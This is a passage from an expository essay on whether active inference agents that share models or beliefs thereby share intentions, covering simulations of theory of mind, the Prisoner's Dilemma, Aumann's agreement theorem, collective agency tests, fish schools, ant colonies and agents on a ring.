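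To plan, the agent predicts what its partner is likely to do, given the partner's beliefs and goals. It updates its view of the world and scores its options against each likely move. Then it considers what each of them would observe next, and repeats the process for later steps. The likelihood messages pass between the agent's own beliefs and its model of its partner, so the two agents exchange nothing.

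Pitliya et al. tested this on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places, and if they met in the same cell they were permanently stuck. Two agents without theory of mind both took the shortest path and collided in the centre. An agent with theory of mind predicted that its partner would go through the centre, and went around it.

In the other task, both agents knew of one apple, in the bottom right corner, and were equally far from it. Neither knew whether there were apples elsewhere. Two ordinary agents went for the same apple, and only one got it. The agent with theory of mind left the known apple to its partner and chose, with a probability of 0.95, to explore another cell, and both agents ended up with an apple.

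These are single illustrated runs, without statistics over many trials. The agent was told its partner's goals and could always see where its partner was. Only one of the two had theory of mind, and it assumed its partner didn't reason about others. If both agents planned this way, each might leave the known apple to the other.

The ordinary agents in the apple task had the same kind of model, the same belief about the apple and the same preference for eating, which led them to compete. The agents in the successful pair had different expectations. The one with theory of mind predicted its partner's route, while the partner planned without any such prediction. They had no joint intention either. The agent that gave way served only its own preferences, because its score contains no term for its partner's success.

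### Where expectation and intention come apart

Two agents can share an expectation without cooperating. Suppose two robots are racing for one charger, and both are 90% sure that robot A will get there first. A's preferences give that result a probability of 0.9, while B's give the opposite result 0.9. The risk term in expected free energy, which measures the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes, is therefore zero for A and 1.76 nats for B. If A's wheel jams, B will overtake it, whereas a cooperative partner would stop to help.

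People can also share an expectation of something that nobody intends, as when drivers on a holiday weekend all expect a traffic jam at the same junction. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both lists say butter and the man has bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote.

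Protentions are like the detective's list because an agent corrects them when they turn out to be wrong. When the walker finds a sign on the oak tree, she changes her expectations rather than removing the sign. The array C, which encodes preferences, is more like the shopping list, because an agent that fails to get what it prefers normally keeps the preference and tries something else. Active inference describes both as probabilities, which makes them easy to confuse. Two agents that share only the sedimented knowledge in A and B can make the same predictions, but they don't share preferences.

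One reviewer of the 2024 paper made a similar objection, that protention is "relevant to goal-seeking behavior, but not a goal in itself". The reviewer also asked whether two people far apart who each reach for a cookie at the same moment share a protention. The researchers agreed with the general point and said they should have called shared protentions a necessary condition for shared intentionality, but they did not directly answer the cookie question.

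Even the weaker claim needs a qualification, because people can act together without expecting the same outcome. Two people can look for a lost dog together when only one of them expects to find it. They probably do need some common expectations about each other's part, such as who is searching which side of the river.

Sharing the preferences C as well would bring the agents closer to a joint intention, but it wouldn't be enough. If both robots prefer "I get the charger", their shared preference makes them compete. Even if both prefer the same result for everybody, each may pursue it alone, like Searle's graduates without the pact.

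### What commitment and obligation add

Even in a single agent, commitment separates intention from expectation. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a household robot, Bobby, which intends to buy food and therefore believes that it will be able to cook later. If Bobby gives up that intention, it must also give up the belief and any plans that rest on it. By contrast, its belief that it can't afford both food and cleaning equipment doesn't depend on what it intends.

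In this logic, an agent that intends an action cannot believe that the conditions for it will fail, but it doesn't have to believe that they will hold. Bobby can plan a dinner without knowing whether the guests are coming. An agent can therefore intend things it doesn't yet expect, and it treats what it intends as settled while planning the rest. A coherent plan can still be unacceptable. Van Zee and colleagues point out that if robbing a bank were the only way to afford both purchases, Bobby's plans could imply that it will rob one.

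The agents in the maze have no such commitments to each other. They keep inferring the joint goal as evidence comes in. When the experimenters changed one agent's mind about the goal, its partner adapted after one or two failed trials. Neither agent's model represented the change as a breach, whereas friends on a walk would expect an explanation if one of them changed plans.

Gilbert's obligations also differ from expectations because they don't depend on how predictable someone is. A friend who is always half an hour late is easy to predict but still owes an apology, while a stranger who stops walking may surprise you without owing you anything. The 2024 paper uses the term "deontic value", which suggests obligation, but the term refers to how strongly seeing others do something leads an agent to do the same. Someone can follow a worn path through a park, for example, without having promised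 anything to the people who wore it.

Designers can at least build in the behaviour that goes with a commitment. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed around 1990 that a team member who discovers that the joint goal is impossible, or already achieved, must try to tell the others before dropping it. Suppose two robots have agreed to meet at a heavy crate, and one learns that the door is locked. Without the rule, it leaves for another job and its partner waits. An active inference agent could follow the rule if its C array gave a low probability to leaving a partner uninformed. The designer would have to add that preference, because it wouldn't follow from a shared model of the door, the crate or the route.

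### When a group counts as one agent

Some groups behave like a single agent whatever their members intend. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for this that does not depend on the members' mental states. A group counts as a collective agent if one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with a goal.

The test compares a detailed causal model of the members with a simple model that contains the group as one agent. A function τ translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and ω translates interventions, such as changing a member's preferences. In simplified notation, the simple model passes if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

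$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\mid \text{do}(y)\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^{*}\mid \text{do}(\omega(y))\big)$$

where V and V* are the variables of the two models. Predicting what the group normally does is therefore not enough. The simple model must also predict what the group would do if someone changed its circumstances. The strangers on the hill would fail such a test, because redirecting one of them to another hill would leave the other's route unchanged.

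Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to a common design in machine learning, the actor-critic system. The critic learns to predict the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims to maximise the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a one-step version, the whole system is equivalent to a single agent that does.

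They also simulated five countries whose citizens, 1,000 in all, vote on how much their country may pollute. The interventions changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers then tried to predict each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as a single agent, and compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed no change.

| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline |
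|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (payments make honest voting worthwhile) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median of the votes | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first two methods turn a country into something close to one agent, but the random choice doesn't. Jørgensen and colleagues offer this as an illustration with deliberately simple assumptions. They also require an agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances. This excludes the trivial solution in which anything counts as a rational agent because every action satisfies its goal equally well.

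Members of such a group don't need a common model, a common goal or any expectations about each other. The actor and the critic have different objectives, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as another possible case. This differs from the usual criterion in active inference, under which a group is an agent if it has its own Markov blanket. *As One and Many* separates the question of whether a group is an agent from the questions of what kind of model an agent needs to live among others and how agents change one another by interacting.

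Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has. The test can also give warning of this, whereas asking whether the members share an intention would not, because none of them has to intend what the group does.

Conversely, the pair in the apple task looks like one agent that wants both members fed. One could test this by placing a single apple next to the agent with theory of mind and making it worth ten times as much to its partner. An agent acting for the pair would leave the apple for its partner, but the agent that Pitliya et al. designed would eat it, because its score counts only its own preferences.

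## Why agreement on the facts does not settle conflicts of interest

The agent that would eat the apple may know that its partner would get ten times as much out of it, so it hasn't made a mistake that its partner could correct by sharing beliefs. Many conflicts do rest on mistakes. If two robots both want to deliver a crate quickly, and only one of them knows that the lift is broken, they will stop disagreeing about the route once both know. Game theorists have worked out when two reasoners must agree about a fact, and their result doesn't involve the reasoners' goals.

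### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents with the same prior beliefs cannot agree to disagree. If each learns something privately and updates by Bayes' theorem, and their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

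Robot A's private information divides the situations compatible with the robots' common knowledge into groups. A must give the event the same probability, say 0.7, in every group, because otherwise that probability would not be common knowledge. The event's probability across all the situations together is therefore also 0.7. By the same reasoning, robot B's probability for the event must equal the event's probability across all the situations. The robots have the same prior, so this overall probability is the same for both, and B's probability must also be 0.7.

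The theorem fails without a common prior. The two robots that started at 0.2 and 0.5 and exchanged only their evidence ended at 0.31 and 0.64, and repeating these estimates to each other would not bring them closer. Agents can also agree without having used everything they know. For example, robot A can see one corridor and robot B another, each independently as likely to be blocked as clear, and both robots estimate the probability that the corridors are in the same condition. Whatever either robot sees, it answers 0.5. They agree, and both know it, but if they told each other what they saw, they would be certain of the answer.

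The theorem concerns what agents believe, not what they want. Two robots with a common prior that keep exchanging their probabilities will end up agreeing on how likely robot A is to reach the charger first. They will even agree on how likely it is that A needs the charger more, but robot B may still race A to it.

### The same preference in two robots

Now suppose the robots are exact copies, with the same arrays A to D, and there is only one charger. In both robots, the preference array C gives a probability of 0.9 to "I hold the charger" and 0.1 to "the other robot holds it". The word "I" refers to a different robot in each copy, so the two arrays contain the same numbers but favour opposite outcomes:

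| Outcome | Robot A's preference | Robot B's preference |
|---|---|---|
| "I hold the charger" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Robot A holds the charger" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The robots conflict because they have the same preference. If B's designer had given it a different one, such as for the far end of the corridor, they would not conflict. Immanuel Kant mocked the idea that wanting the same thing brings harmony, using a pledge he attributed to King Francis I of France to want whatever his fellow monarch Charles V wanted, which was Milan.

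A designer could instead have both robots' arrays name the same robot, so that both prefer robot A to hold the charger. This ends the conflict, but B will then let its own battery run down so that A can charge. Agents with "the same preferences" may therefore be rivals or a team, depending on whether each agent's preferences are about itself or about a particular named agent.

### A weight on the partner's payoff

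The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much two agents can achieve by predicting each other. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives your payoff first and your partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does. If both defect, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The players can know all of this, including each other's payoffs, and still both defect.

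An agent can escape if it cares about what its partner gets. In their empathy model, Albarracin and colleagues give the agent an other-regarding weight, λ, between 0 and 1. The agent scores each choice by adding (1 − λ) times its own expected payoff to λ times its partner's. If p is the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating, the expected payoffs are:

| | Your expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff |
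|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3p | 5 − 2p |
| You defect | 1 + 4p | 1 − p |
| Change if you cooperate | −(1 + p) | 4 − p |

Weighting the two entries in the last row gives the advantage of cooperating:

$$-(1-\lambda)(1+p)+\lambda(4-p)=5\lambda-p-1$$

The agent therefore does better by cooperating when 5λ is greater than p + 1. If λ is 0, this never happens, because p + 1 is at least 1. No belief about the partner, however accurate, will make a purely selfish agent cooperate in a single round.

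The more confident an agent is that its partner will cooperate, the more weight it must give the partner's payoff before it will cooperate itself. It needs a λ above 0.2 if it is sure that its partner will defect, 0.3 if it thinks the chances are even, and 0.4 if it is sure that its partner will cooperate. This is because an agent gains 2 units by exploiting a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, and its cooperation benefits a cooperating partner less (3 units) than a defecting one (4 units). With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability p that the partner cooperates cancels out, and the agent cooperates whenever λ is above one-third.

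### Better prediction without cooperation

In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Albarracin and colleagues report simulations in which pairs of agents played this game for 100 rounds. The agents' generative models had the same form and the same possible outcomes, and both agents knew the payoffs. Some agents also used their partner's moves to estimate how inclined it was to cooperate, how much it reciprocated, how consistent it was and how much it cared about others. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same λ, averaged over 20 runs.

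| λ of both agents | Without learning about the partner | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Cooperation becomes common at about the weight the formula gives for an agent that trusts its partner. Learning about the partner made a clear difference at weights of 0.3 and 0.4, so prediction helps agents that already care somewhat about each other.

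Learning about each other didn't lead agents that cared only about themselves (λ = 0) to cooperate with each other. In 25 runs for each pairing, two such agents without learning both defected in every round. Two that could learn never cooperated at the same time, and both defected in 96% of rounds. Agents with the same ability to learn and a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The result for selfish agents was certain in advance, because they looked only one round ahead and the formula rules out cooperation at λ = 0. The simulations confirm that the learning mechanism doesn't introduce concern for the partner in some other way.

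Caring agents did badly when their concern was one-sided. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that kept defecting, and earned 4.99 units less per round than its partner, out of a possible 5. (A later passage in the paper puts the gap at 4.9.) In a separate test against an opponent that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated in at least 97% of rounds and earned nothing.

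According to the formula, recognising an exploiter makes this agent more willing to cooperate. When λ is 0.6, the advantage of cooperating is 1 if the partner is sure to cooperate and 2 if it is sure to defect. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner doesn't reciprocate, but their model doesn't yet do this.

The simulations also included agents that valued their partner's losses. Both agents defected in 100.0% of rounds in these spiteful pairs, compared with 99.9% in selfish pairs. An agent that saw only its partner's moves in this game could not tell whether the partner was hostile or indifferent.

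### When identical agents learn to cooperate

An earlier simulation seems to contradict these results. In *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023), agents that valued only their own payoffs learned to cooperate. The payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agents had no separate model of each other. Each learned from experience how the outcome of one round and its own next choice led to the outcome of the next round.

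Both agents began by defecting, because each thought it might get the payoff of 4. Since its partner was defecting too, each kept getting 2 and gradually stopped expecting a 4. Both then tried cooperating. For a while they switched between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because neither had yet learned what would happen if it defected after a round of mutual cooperation. Eventually both settled on cooperating. Demekas and colleagues derive an approximation in which agents take one and a half times as many rounds to settle on cooperating as to first try it, and do both sooner with a higher learning rate.

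The agents succeeded because they were identical and chose without any randomness, so they made the same move in every round. Each learned that when it defected, both of them defected. The derivation above assumed that the partner's chance of cooperating doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose instead that the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $q_C$ when it cooperates itself and $q_D$ when it defects. With these payoffs, it expects 1 + 2$q_C$ from cooperating and 2 + 2$q_D$ from defecting. Leaving aside the effect of uncertainty on its score, a selfish agent will cooperate if

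$$q_C-q_D>\tfrac12$$

For the two identical agents, the difference is 1.

The pattern they learned is real, but neither agent's move causes the other's, because they move at the same time. An agent that defected alone would have received 4, but neither found this out, because whenever one defected, the other did too.

Cooperation became fragile when the agents learned at different speeds. The faster learner was the first to try cooperating. It got the lowest payoff while its partner got the highest, which discouraged it from cooperating again and encouraged its partner to keep defecting. Unless both later happened to cooperate in the same round, they kept defecting permanently. With some randomness in their choices, the agents reached cooperation under more combinations of learning rates, though cooperation still worked best when the rates were similar.

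This is the best evidence in the proponents' favour, because being alike led selfish agents to cooperate. But the agents shared their learning rate and their way of choosing actions as well as their model of the game, and agents from different developers are unlikely to share all three. The game also has an outcome, mutual cooperation, that both players prefer to mutual defection, whereas two robots that each want sole use of one charger have no such outcome.

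### Preferences as beliefs

Proponents of shared models have a good reply to the charger example. Since C is part of the generative model, two agents that shared the entire model would also share their goals. On this view, the charger robots don't have the same model, because their C arrays differ once the outcomes are labeled with the robots' names.

The reply is formally correct, but it helps only if agents can come to share C in the way they come to share other beliefs. Demekas and colleagues show what a preference looks like as a belief. They turn the payoffs into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, which gives these values:

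| Outcome for the agent | Payoff | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| It defects and its partner cooperates | 4 | 64% |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 24% |
| Both defect | 2 | 9% |
| It cooperates and its partner defects | 1 | 3% |

Each agent thus gives a probability of 64% to exploiting the other. These probabilities cannot both be right, since the two outcomes exclude each other. If they were ordinary beliefs, the agents would have to revise them after sharing them. In Aumann's setting, agents converge because each treats the other's opinion as evidence about the world. But one agent's wanting the charger is not evidence that the other should stop wanting it.

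If robot A treated its 0.9 as an ordinary belief and lowered it every time B reached the charger first, A would eventually stop trying. Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), separates the two kinds of belief by giving each agent a world model for what it expects and a preference model for what it wants.

### Whose preferences prevail

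If two agents share one C array, someone or something has to decide what goes into it. The robots could merge their preferences as the lookouts merge their beliefs, by adding log-probabilities. Robot A's preference for holding the charger has log-odds of 2.20, and B's opposite preference has −2.20. These sum to zero, so the pair has no preference about who gets the charger. If B's developer had set B's preference to 0.99 instead of 0.9, B's log-odds would be −4.60. The merged preference would then give A's holding the charger a probability of 8%, and B would get it.

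The lookouts' confidence reflected what they had seen, but a strong preference may reflect only the number its designer chose. Every designer would then have a reason to choose a more extreme number.

The agents could instead adjust to each other gradually, as the songbirds did with their song parameter. But an agent with a precise prior adjusts less than one with a vague prior, so the outcome would largely favor the more stubborn agent.

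Another method is to set λ at 0.5 for both agents. Each then values the two payoffs equally, so they have the same objective. They therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever they expect of each other. The method requires a common scale for their payoffs. If one developer multiplies its agent's payoffs by ten, that agent's interests count ten times as much.

In practice, designers usually decide what agents prefer. Torresan and colleagues note that when active inference agents perform tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning, researchers commonly treat the task's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. If a designer gives two agents a common goal in this way, they share it because of the designer's choice, whether or not they also share beliefs.

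One agent can also persuade another to agree with it without changing the other's beliefs or values. Hyland models a student who is choosing between computer science and medicine. Medicine has the higher expected salary, which is worth 80 points to her, compared with 50 for computer science. Computer science is less difficult, which is worth 20 points, compared with 10 for medicine. If she gives both features equal attention, medicine wins by 45 to 35. If an adviser who prefers computer science keeps mentioning the difficulty until it takes up 80% of her attention, computer science wins by 26 to 24. She now agrees with the adviser, although her facts and values are the same as before. An observer who saw only their agreement could mistake it for a shared goal.

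### Individual and joint minimisation

*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) combines active inference with game theory to study what happens when each agent minimises its own free energy. The simulated agents keep separate beliefs about each opponent and use them to plan in repeated games. In games with several Nash equilibria, the agents do not necessarily minimise the expected free energy of the group as a whole.

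In *Free-Energy Equilibria*, Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) use an agent's free energy to measure how far the future it expects is from the future it prefers. Such agents may reach what they call a free-energy equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its own free energy by changing only its own plan. Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation by comparing this equilibrium with joint minimisation, in which the agents choose their plans to lower their total free energy.

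The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how large the difference can be. In a simple version of these agents, the log-odds of cooperating equal the gain from cooperating multiplied by a precision, β, which sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. An agent that counts only its own payoff has a gain of −(1 + p). For a pair that counts both payoffs, the gain is the sum of the two changes in the earlier table, or 3 − 2p. When both agents cooperate with the probability they expect of each other, the results are:

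| Precision β | Chance that an agent cooperates if each minimises its own free energy | Chance if they minimise the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 98% |

The selfish agents cooperate at all only because they sometimes choose the worse option, and as they become more precise they cooperate less.

Hyland assumes in his main results on these equilibria that the agents know the rules of the game, how likely each observation is, and one another's payoffs and plans. Belief sharing could not be expected to provide all of this, and even with this knowledge the two columns still differ. Belief sharing might help agents reach the equilibrium, since they would need to know a lot about each other, but the equilibrium may be mutual defection.

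Common signals can help more in a different kind of game. Hyland also defines a version of the equilibrium for agents whose plans are correlated, like those of drivers at a traffic light. Suppose two robots usually crash when they race for the charger, and each would rather lose the charger than crash. A coin toss that both can see lets them take turns, and neither has a reason to ignore it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin toss does not help, because each player does better by defecting whatever the coin shows.

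*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) derives an approximate Nash equilibrium from a free energy defined for the whole system. A Nash equilibrium need not be cooperative, since mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one. The framework also measures how much a group gains beyond what its members could get separately, and calls a positive value emergent cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperators get 6 units in total and each player can secure only 1 alone, the pair's value is 4. Selfish agents that play once will defect and forgo those 4 units.

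### Repeated play

Selfish agents have a reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3/(1 − δ). If you defect now, you get 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating gives you at least as much if δ is one-half or more.

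Planning ahead makes an agent cooperate only if it expects its partner to reward cooperation or retaliate against defection. Albarracin and colleagues tested agents with a λ of 0.3 against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. Agents that considered only the current round cooperated 47.0% of the time, while agents that looked two rounds ahead cooperated 94.7% of the time and earned more. But when both agents had a λ of 0.4 and only one looked ahead, planning three rounds instead of one lowered mutual cooperation from 52.9% to 46.1%. The partner's later moves hardly depended on what the planner did, so the planner had little to gain by cooperating.

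Sharing one more true belief can even destroy cooperation. If both players know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because their choices can no longer affect later rounds. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Two selfish robots that learn they will go out of service on Friday might therefore do worse than if they had not known the date.

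### Contracts

Agents can also change the payoffs. If each signs an enforceable contract to pay a fine of more than 2 units whenever it defects, cooperation becomes each agent's better choice, whatever it expects the other to do. This works for selfish agents that have no model of each other. In his thesis, Hyland studies contracts that an outside party designs when it can observe only some of what the agents do, and arrangements in which agents give each other part of their limited resources as an incentive.

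A payment could settle the conflict over the charger. Suppose the charger is worth 10 units to robot A and 4 to robot B. If B has the right to use it next and A pays B 7 units for its turn, each gains 3 units. But the robots must first agree on who has that right, and they cannot work that out from their models of the corridor, the battery or the charger. Each also has a reason to misstate what the charger is worth to it, so the problem of cheap talk returns.

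Belief sharing would help with enforcement, because a fine for defecting works only if the robots can establish who defected. Two robots that both saw B block the corridor can settle that question, provided that B has agreed in advance to be bound by what they saw.

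## Group behaviour from agents that minimise surprise

Fish school without any prior agreement, and a fish can turn with the others without knowing where the school is going. Researchers in active inference have simulated such groups to find out how much order can arise when agents exchange no explicit beliefs and have no common goal.

A group can be orderly without performing well, and it can be both without its members making sacrifices to cooperate. A group is orderly if its members' behaviour forms a regular pattern, as it did even in the polarised networks of agents that posted hashtags. It performs well if it meets some standard, such as finding food. Its members make sacrifices to cooperate if they accept less of what they prefer so that others get more. An orderly school of fish can swim into a net, and a group can find food without any member giving anything up.

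### Keeping a distance

Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, simulated schools of 50 agents. Each agent looks ahead and to the sides through four sectors of 60 degrees. In each sector it senses the average distance to neighbours within 5 units, and how fast that distance is changing. Its generative model contains only these distances, and it expects them to return to a fixed value, which is 1 in the default version. The agent acts only by changing its heading, **v**. With a single sector, the rule is

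$$\frac{d\mathbf v}{dt}=\pi\,(y'-\mu')\,\hat{\mathbf r}$$

where $y'$ is the rate of change it senses, $\mu'$ is the rate it expects, π is the precision it gives to that sense, and $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is the average direction to its neighbours.

Suppose an agent expects any departure from a distance of 1 to shrink by half its size per second, and its neighbours are swimming parallel to it, so the distance isn't changing. At a distance of 2, the agent expects the gap to close by 0.5 units per second. The error is +0.5, and the agent turns towards its neighbours. At a distance of 0.5, it expects the gap to widen by 0.25, so the error is −0.25 and it turns away. At a distance of 1 there is no error and it keeps its heading. (This leaves out the agent's adjustment of its own estimate to the evidence.)

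Older models of flocking give each animal separate forces of attraction and repulsion, and often a third force that aligns it with its neighbours. In the surprise-minimising model, attraction and repulsion both come from one prediction error. The model has no alignment force, which agrees with experiments on two species of fish, but the agents still respond to their neighbours' headings because these affect how fast the distance between them changes. Depending on the parameters, the simulated schools swam in one direction, circled around their centre or swarmed in disorder.

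Heins and colleagues say that they built no explicit goals into the agents. That is true of the group, since no agent represents a school, but the expected distance between neighbours acts as a preference, and the designers chose its value. The schools hold together because these preferences are compatible, unlike those of the two robots with one charger. Two agents that both prefer a distance of 1 can both have it. If one preferred a distance of 1 and its neighbour a distance of 4, the first would chase and the second would flee, and their movements would also be orderly.

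### Precision, leaders and false alarms

The strength of an agent's response is proportional to the precision it assigns to its senses and to the square of the smoothness it attributes to sensory noise. Heins and colleagues varied both parameters, running 500 trials for each combination. As either increased, the schools swam less in one direction and circled more. They tended to break apart at both very low and very high values, so agents can stay together without believing that their senses are very precise.

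In another experiment, some members of a group of 30 also sensed their distance to a target 10 units away and expected that distance to shrink to zero. The group succeeded if it came within a quarter of a unit of the target in 15 seconds without splitting up. It succeeded more often when more members knew about the target, but success also depended on the precision that agents gave to their neighbours' positions. If this precision was too high, agents attended so strongly to each other that the informed members could not steer the group. If it was too low, the informed members reached the target and left the rest behind.

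The group performs well, but only some members have the goal by which Heins and colleagues judge it. The others go along because they want to keep a certain distance from their neighbours, and they never represent the target. Their model gives them no way to distinguish an informed neighbour from one confidently heading for the wrong place.

Heins and colleagues then let each agent learn as it moved, by adjusting its estimate of the smoothness of its sensory noise ten times more slowly than it updated its beliefs. They gave between 1 and 25 members of a 50-agent school false prediction errors that mimicked an object approaching and passing. When a single member received the signal, schools that learned turned more than schools that didn't. Their response also depended more on how many members received it. An animal group needs this sensitivity to react to a predator that only one member has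 seen. The simulation had no predator, however, and the group amplified the false signal just as it would have amplified a real one.

### Ants that seek a scent

Agents can also affect each other through traces they leave in their surroundings, which biologists call stigmergy. In *Active Inferants*, Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues (2021) simulated colonies of 10 to 70 ants foraging in a T-shaped maze on a 40-by-40 grid. The food was at the end of one arm and switched to the other every 500 steps. An ant sensed only the pheromone in its own cell and the eight around it, on a scale of 1 to 10. It preferred denser pheromone and usually moved towards it. An ant that found the food laid pheromone on its way back to the nest.

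None of the ants had a map or a preference for food, but colonies of every size found the food and brought it home. The pheromone built up on one arm and gradually shifted to the other after the food moved. This did not happen in colonies whose ants had no preference for pheromone.

There is little evidence beyond this. Friedman and colleagues show one representative run for each colony size and did not vary the main parameters, so they draw no general conclusion from the finding that colony size affected the number of trips per ant. They describe their measure of how closely the ants kept together as an average distance, and it was about 100 for 10 ants and 900 for 70. But no two cells on this grid are more than about 55 apart, so the measure seems to add up each ant's distances to all the others. Dividing it by the number of other ants gives about 11 and 13, so the large colony was hardly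 more spread out than the small one.

The ants help each other find food without choosing to. Each ant chooses only where to move, and a fixed rule makes it lay pheromone on the way home, at no penalty to itself. The trail doesn't record who laid it or why. An ant that marked a path to the empty arm would draw the others there.

### Two agents on a ring

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) studied when better individuals make a better group. Two agents move around a ring of 60 cells. Each has two equally desirable targets, one shared with the other agent and one of its own. Each agent has to work out its position on the ring from a chemical sensor that gives a yes-or-no signal. The strong agent's sensor has a sensitivity of 0.99 and the weak agent's 0.05. Each can see exactly how far away the other is and how it last moved.

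Kaufmann and colleagues added two abilities. With theory of mind, the weak agent infers its own position from its partner's moves. It knows its partner's targets, so if the partner settles in one place, that place is probably a target. The weak agent can then work out its own position from the distance between the two agents. With goal alignment, both agents drop their private targets and pursue only the shared one.

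The group's performance is measured by imagining many copies of the pair, each on its own ring, and comparing the agents' final positions with a bell curve centred on the food. The difference between the two distributions is the group's free energy. Each version was simulated 180 times.

| Abilities | The weak agent's search | The group's free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | High |
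| Theory of mind | Faster | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment | Slower than with theory of mind | Lower |
| Both | Clearly better | Clearly lower |

Individual and group performance rose together only when the agents had both abilities. Theory of mind helped the weak agent find a target, but about half the time the target was private, and finding it did not help the group.

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence can arise from the agents themselves, without incentives imposed from outside. This holds for theory of mind, since the weak agent improves by using information that was already there. It is much less convincing for goal alignment, because the researchers made the agents drop their private targets by setting the alignment parameter to its maximum. They also defined good group performance as being near the shared target, so the group did better when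 its agents were set to pursue the same goal used to measure performance.

Theory of mind can also mislead an agent. Kaufmann and colleagues limited how much the partner's behaviour could influence an agent's beliefs, because otherwise a weak agent might fix on the path of a partner that was overconfident about where it was going.

### Each agent at its minimum, the group not

In a simplified version of the ring, every agent can be at its own free-energy minimum while the group is not. Suppose each agent has a prior preference of 0.45 for its own target, 0.45 for the shared target and a total of 0.1 for the other 58 cells. A separate group model has a preference of 0.9 for the shared target and 0.05 for each private one. An agent that is sure where it is has a free energy of −ln p, where p is its preference for that cell.

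| | Each agent's free energy | Sum of the two | Group's free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent at its own target | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| Both agents at the shared target | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.11 |

If both agents are at their own targets, neither can lower its free energy by moving alone, even by jumping straight to the shared target. A step to the next cell would raise it from 0.80 to 6.4. But the group's free energy is about twenty times as high as it could be.

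This gap exists only because someone wrote a model for the group that differs from the members' models. The sum of the pair's free energies is already as low as it can be. *As One and Many* leaves open whether a group's free energy under its own model equals the sum of its members' free energies, but in this example the two differ. In social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sum itself is also higher than it needs to be.

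*A Variational Approach to Scripts* claims that a group's minimum of surprise coincides with each member's if all members have the same generative model, in both structure and parameters. This is plausible for cells that form an organ, whose shared model has a place for every cell. The claim fails for the robots with identical arrays and one charger.

Now suppose each agent slightly prefers its own target, giving it probability 0.5 and the shared target 0.4. If both agents moved to the shared target, the group's free energy would still fall from 2.30 to 0.11, but each agent's own free energy would rise by about 0.22. Agents that moved anyway would be cooperating to their own disadvantage. The fish, the ants and the pair on the ring never face this choice. A fish that keeps its distance satisfies its own preference, an ant loses nothing by laying its trail, and the agents on the ring give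 up a target that is no better than the one they keep.

### Describing the group as one agent

Researchers can try to infer a group's model from its behaviour instead of writing one for it. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) reports an exact answer for a network of specially designed agents. Together, the agents behave like a spin glass, a physics model of many interacting magnets. This behaviour amounts to drawing samples from the beliefs of a larger model that no individual agent has. The match is "very fragile" and breaks after simple changes to the agents or to how they interact.

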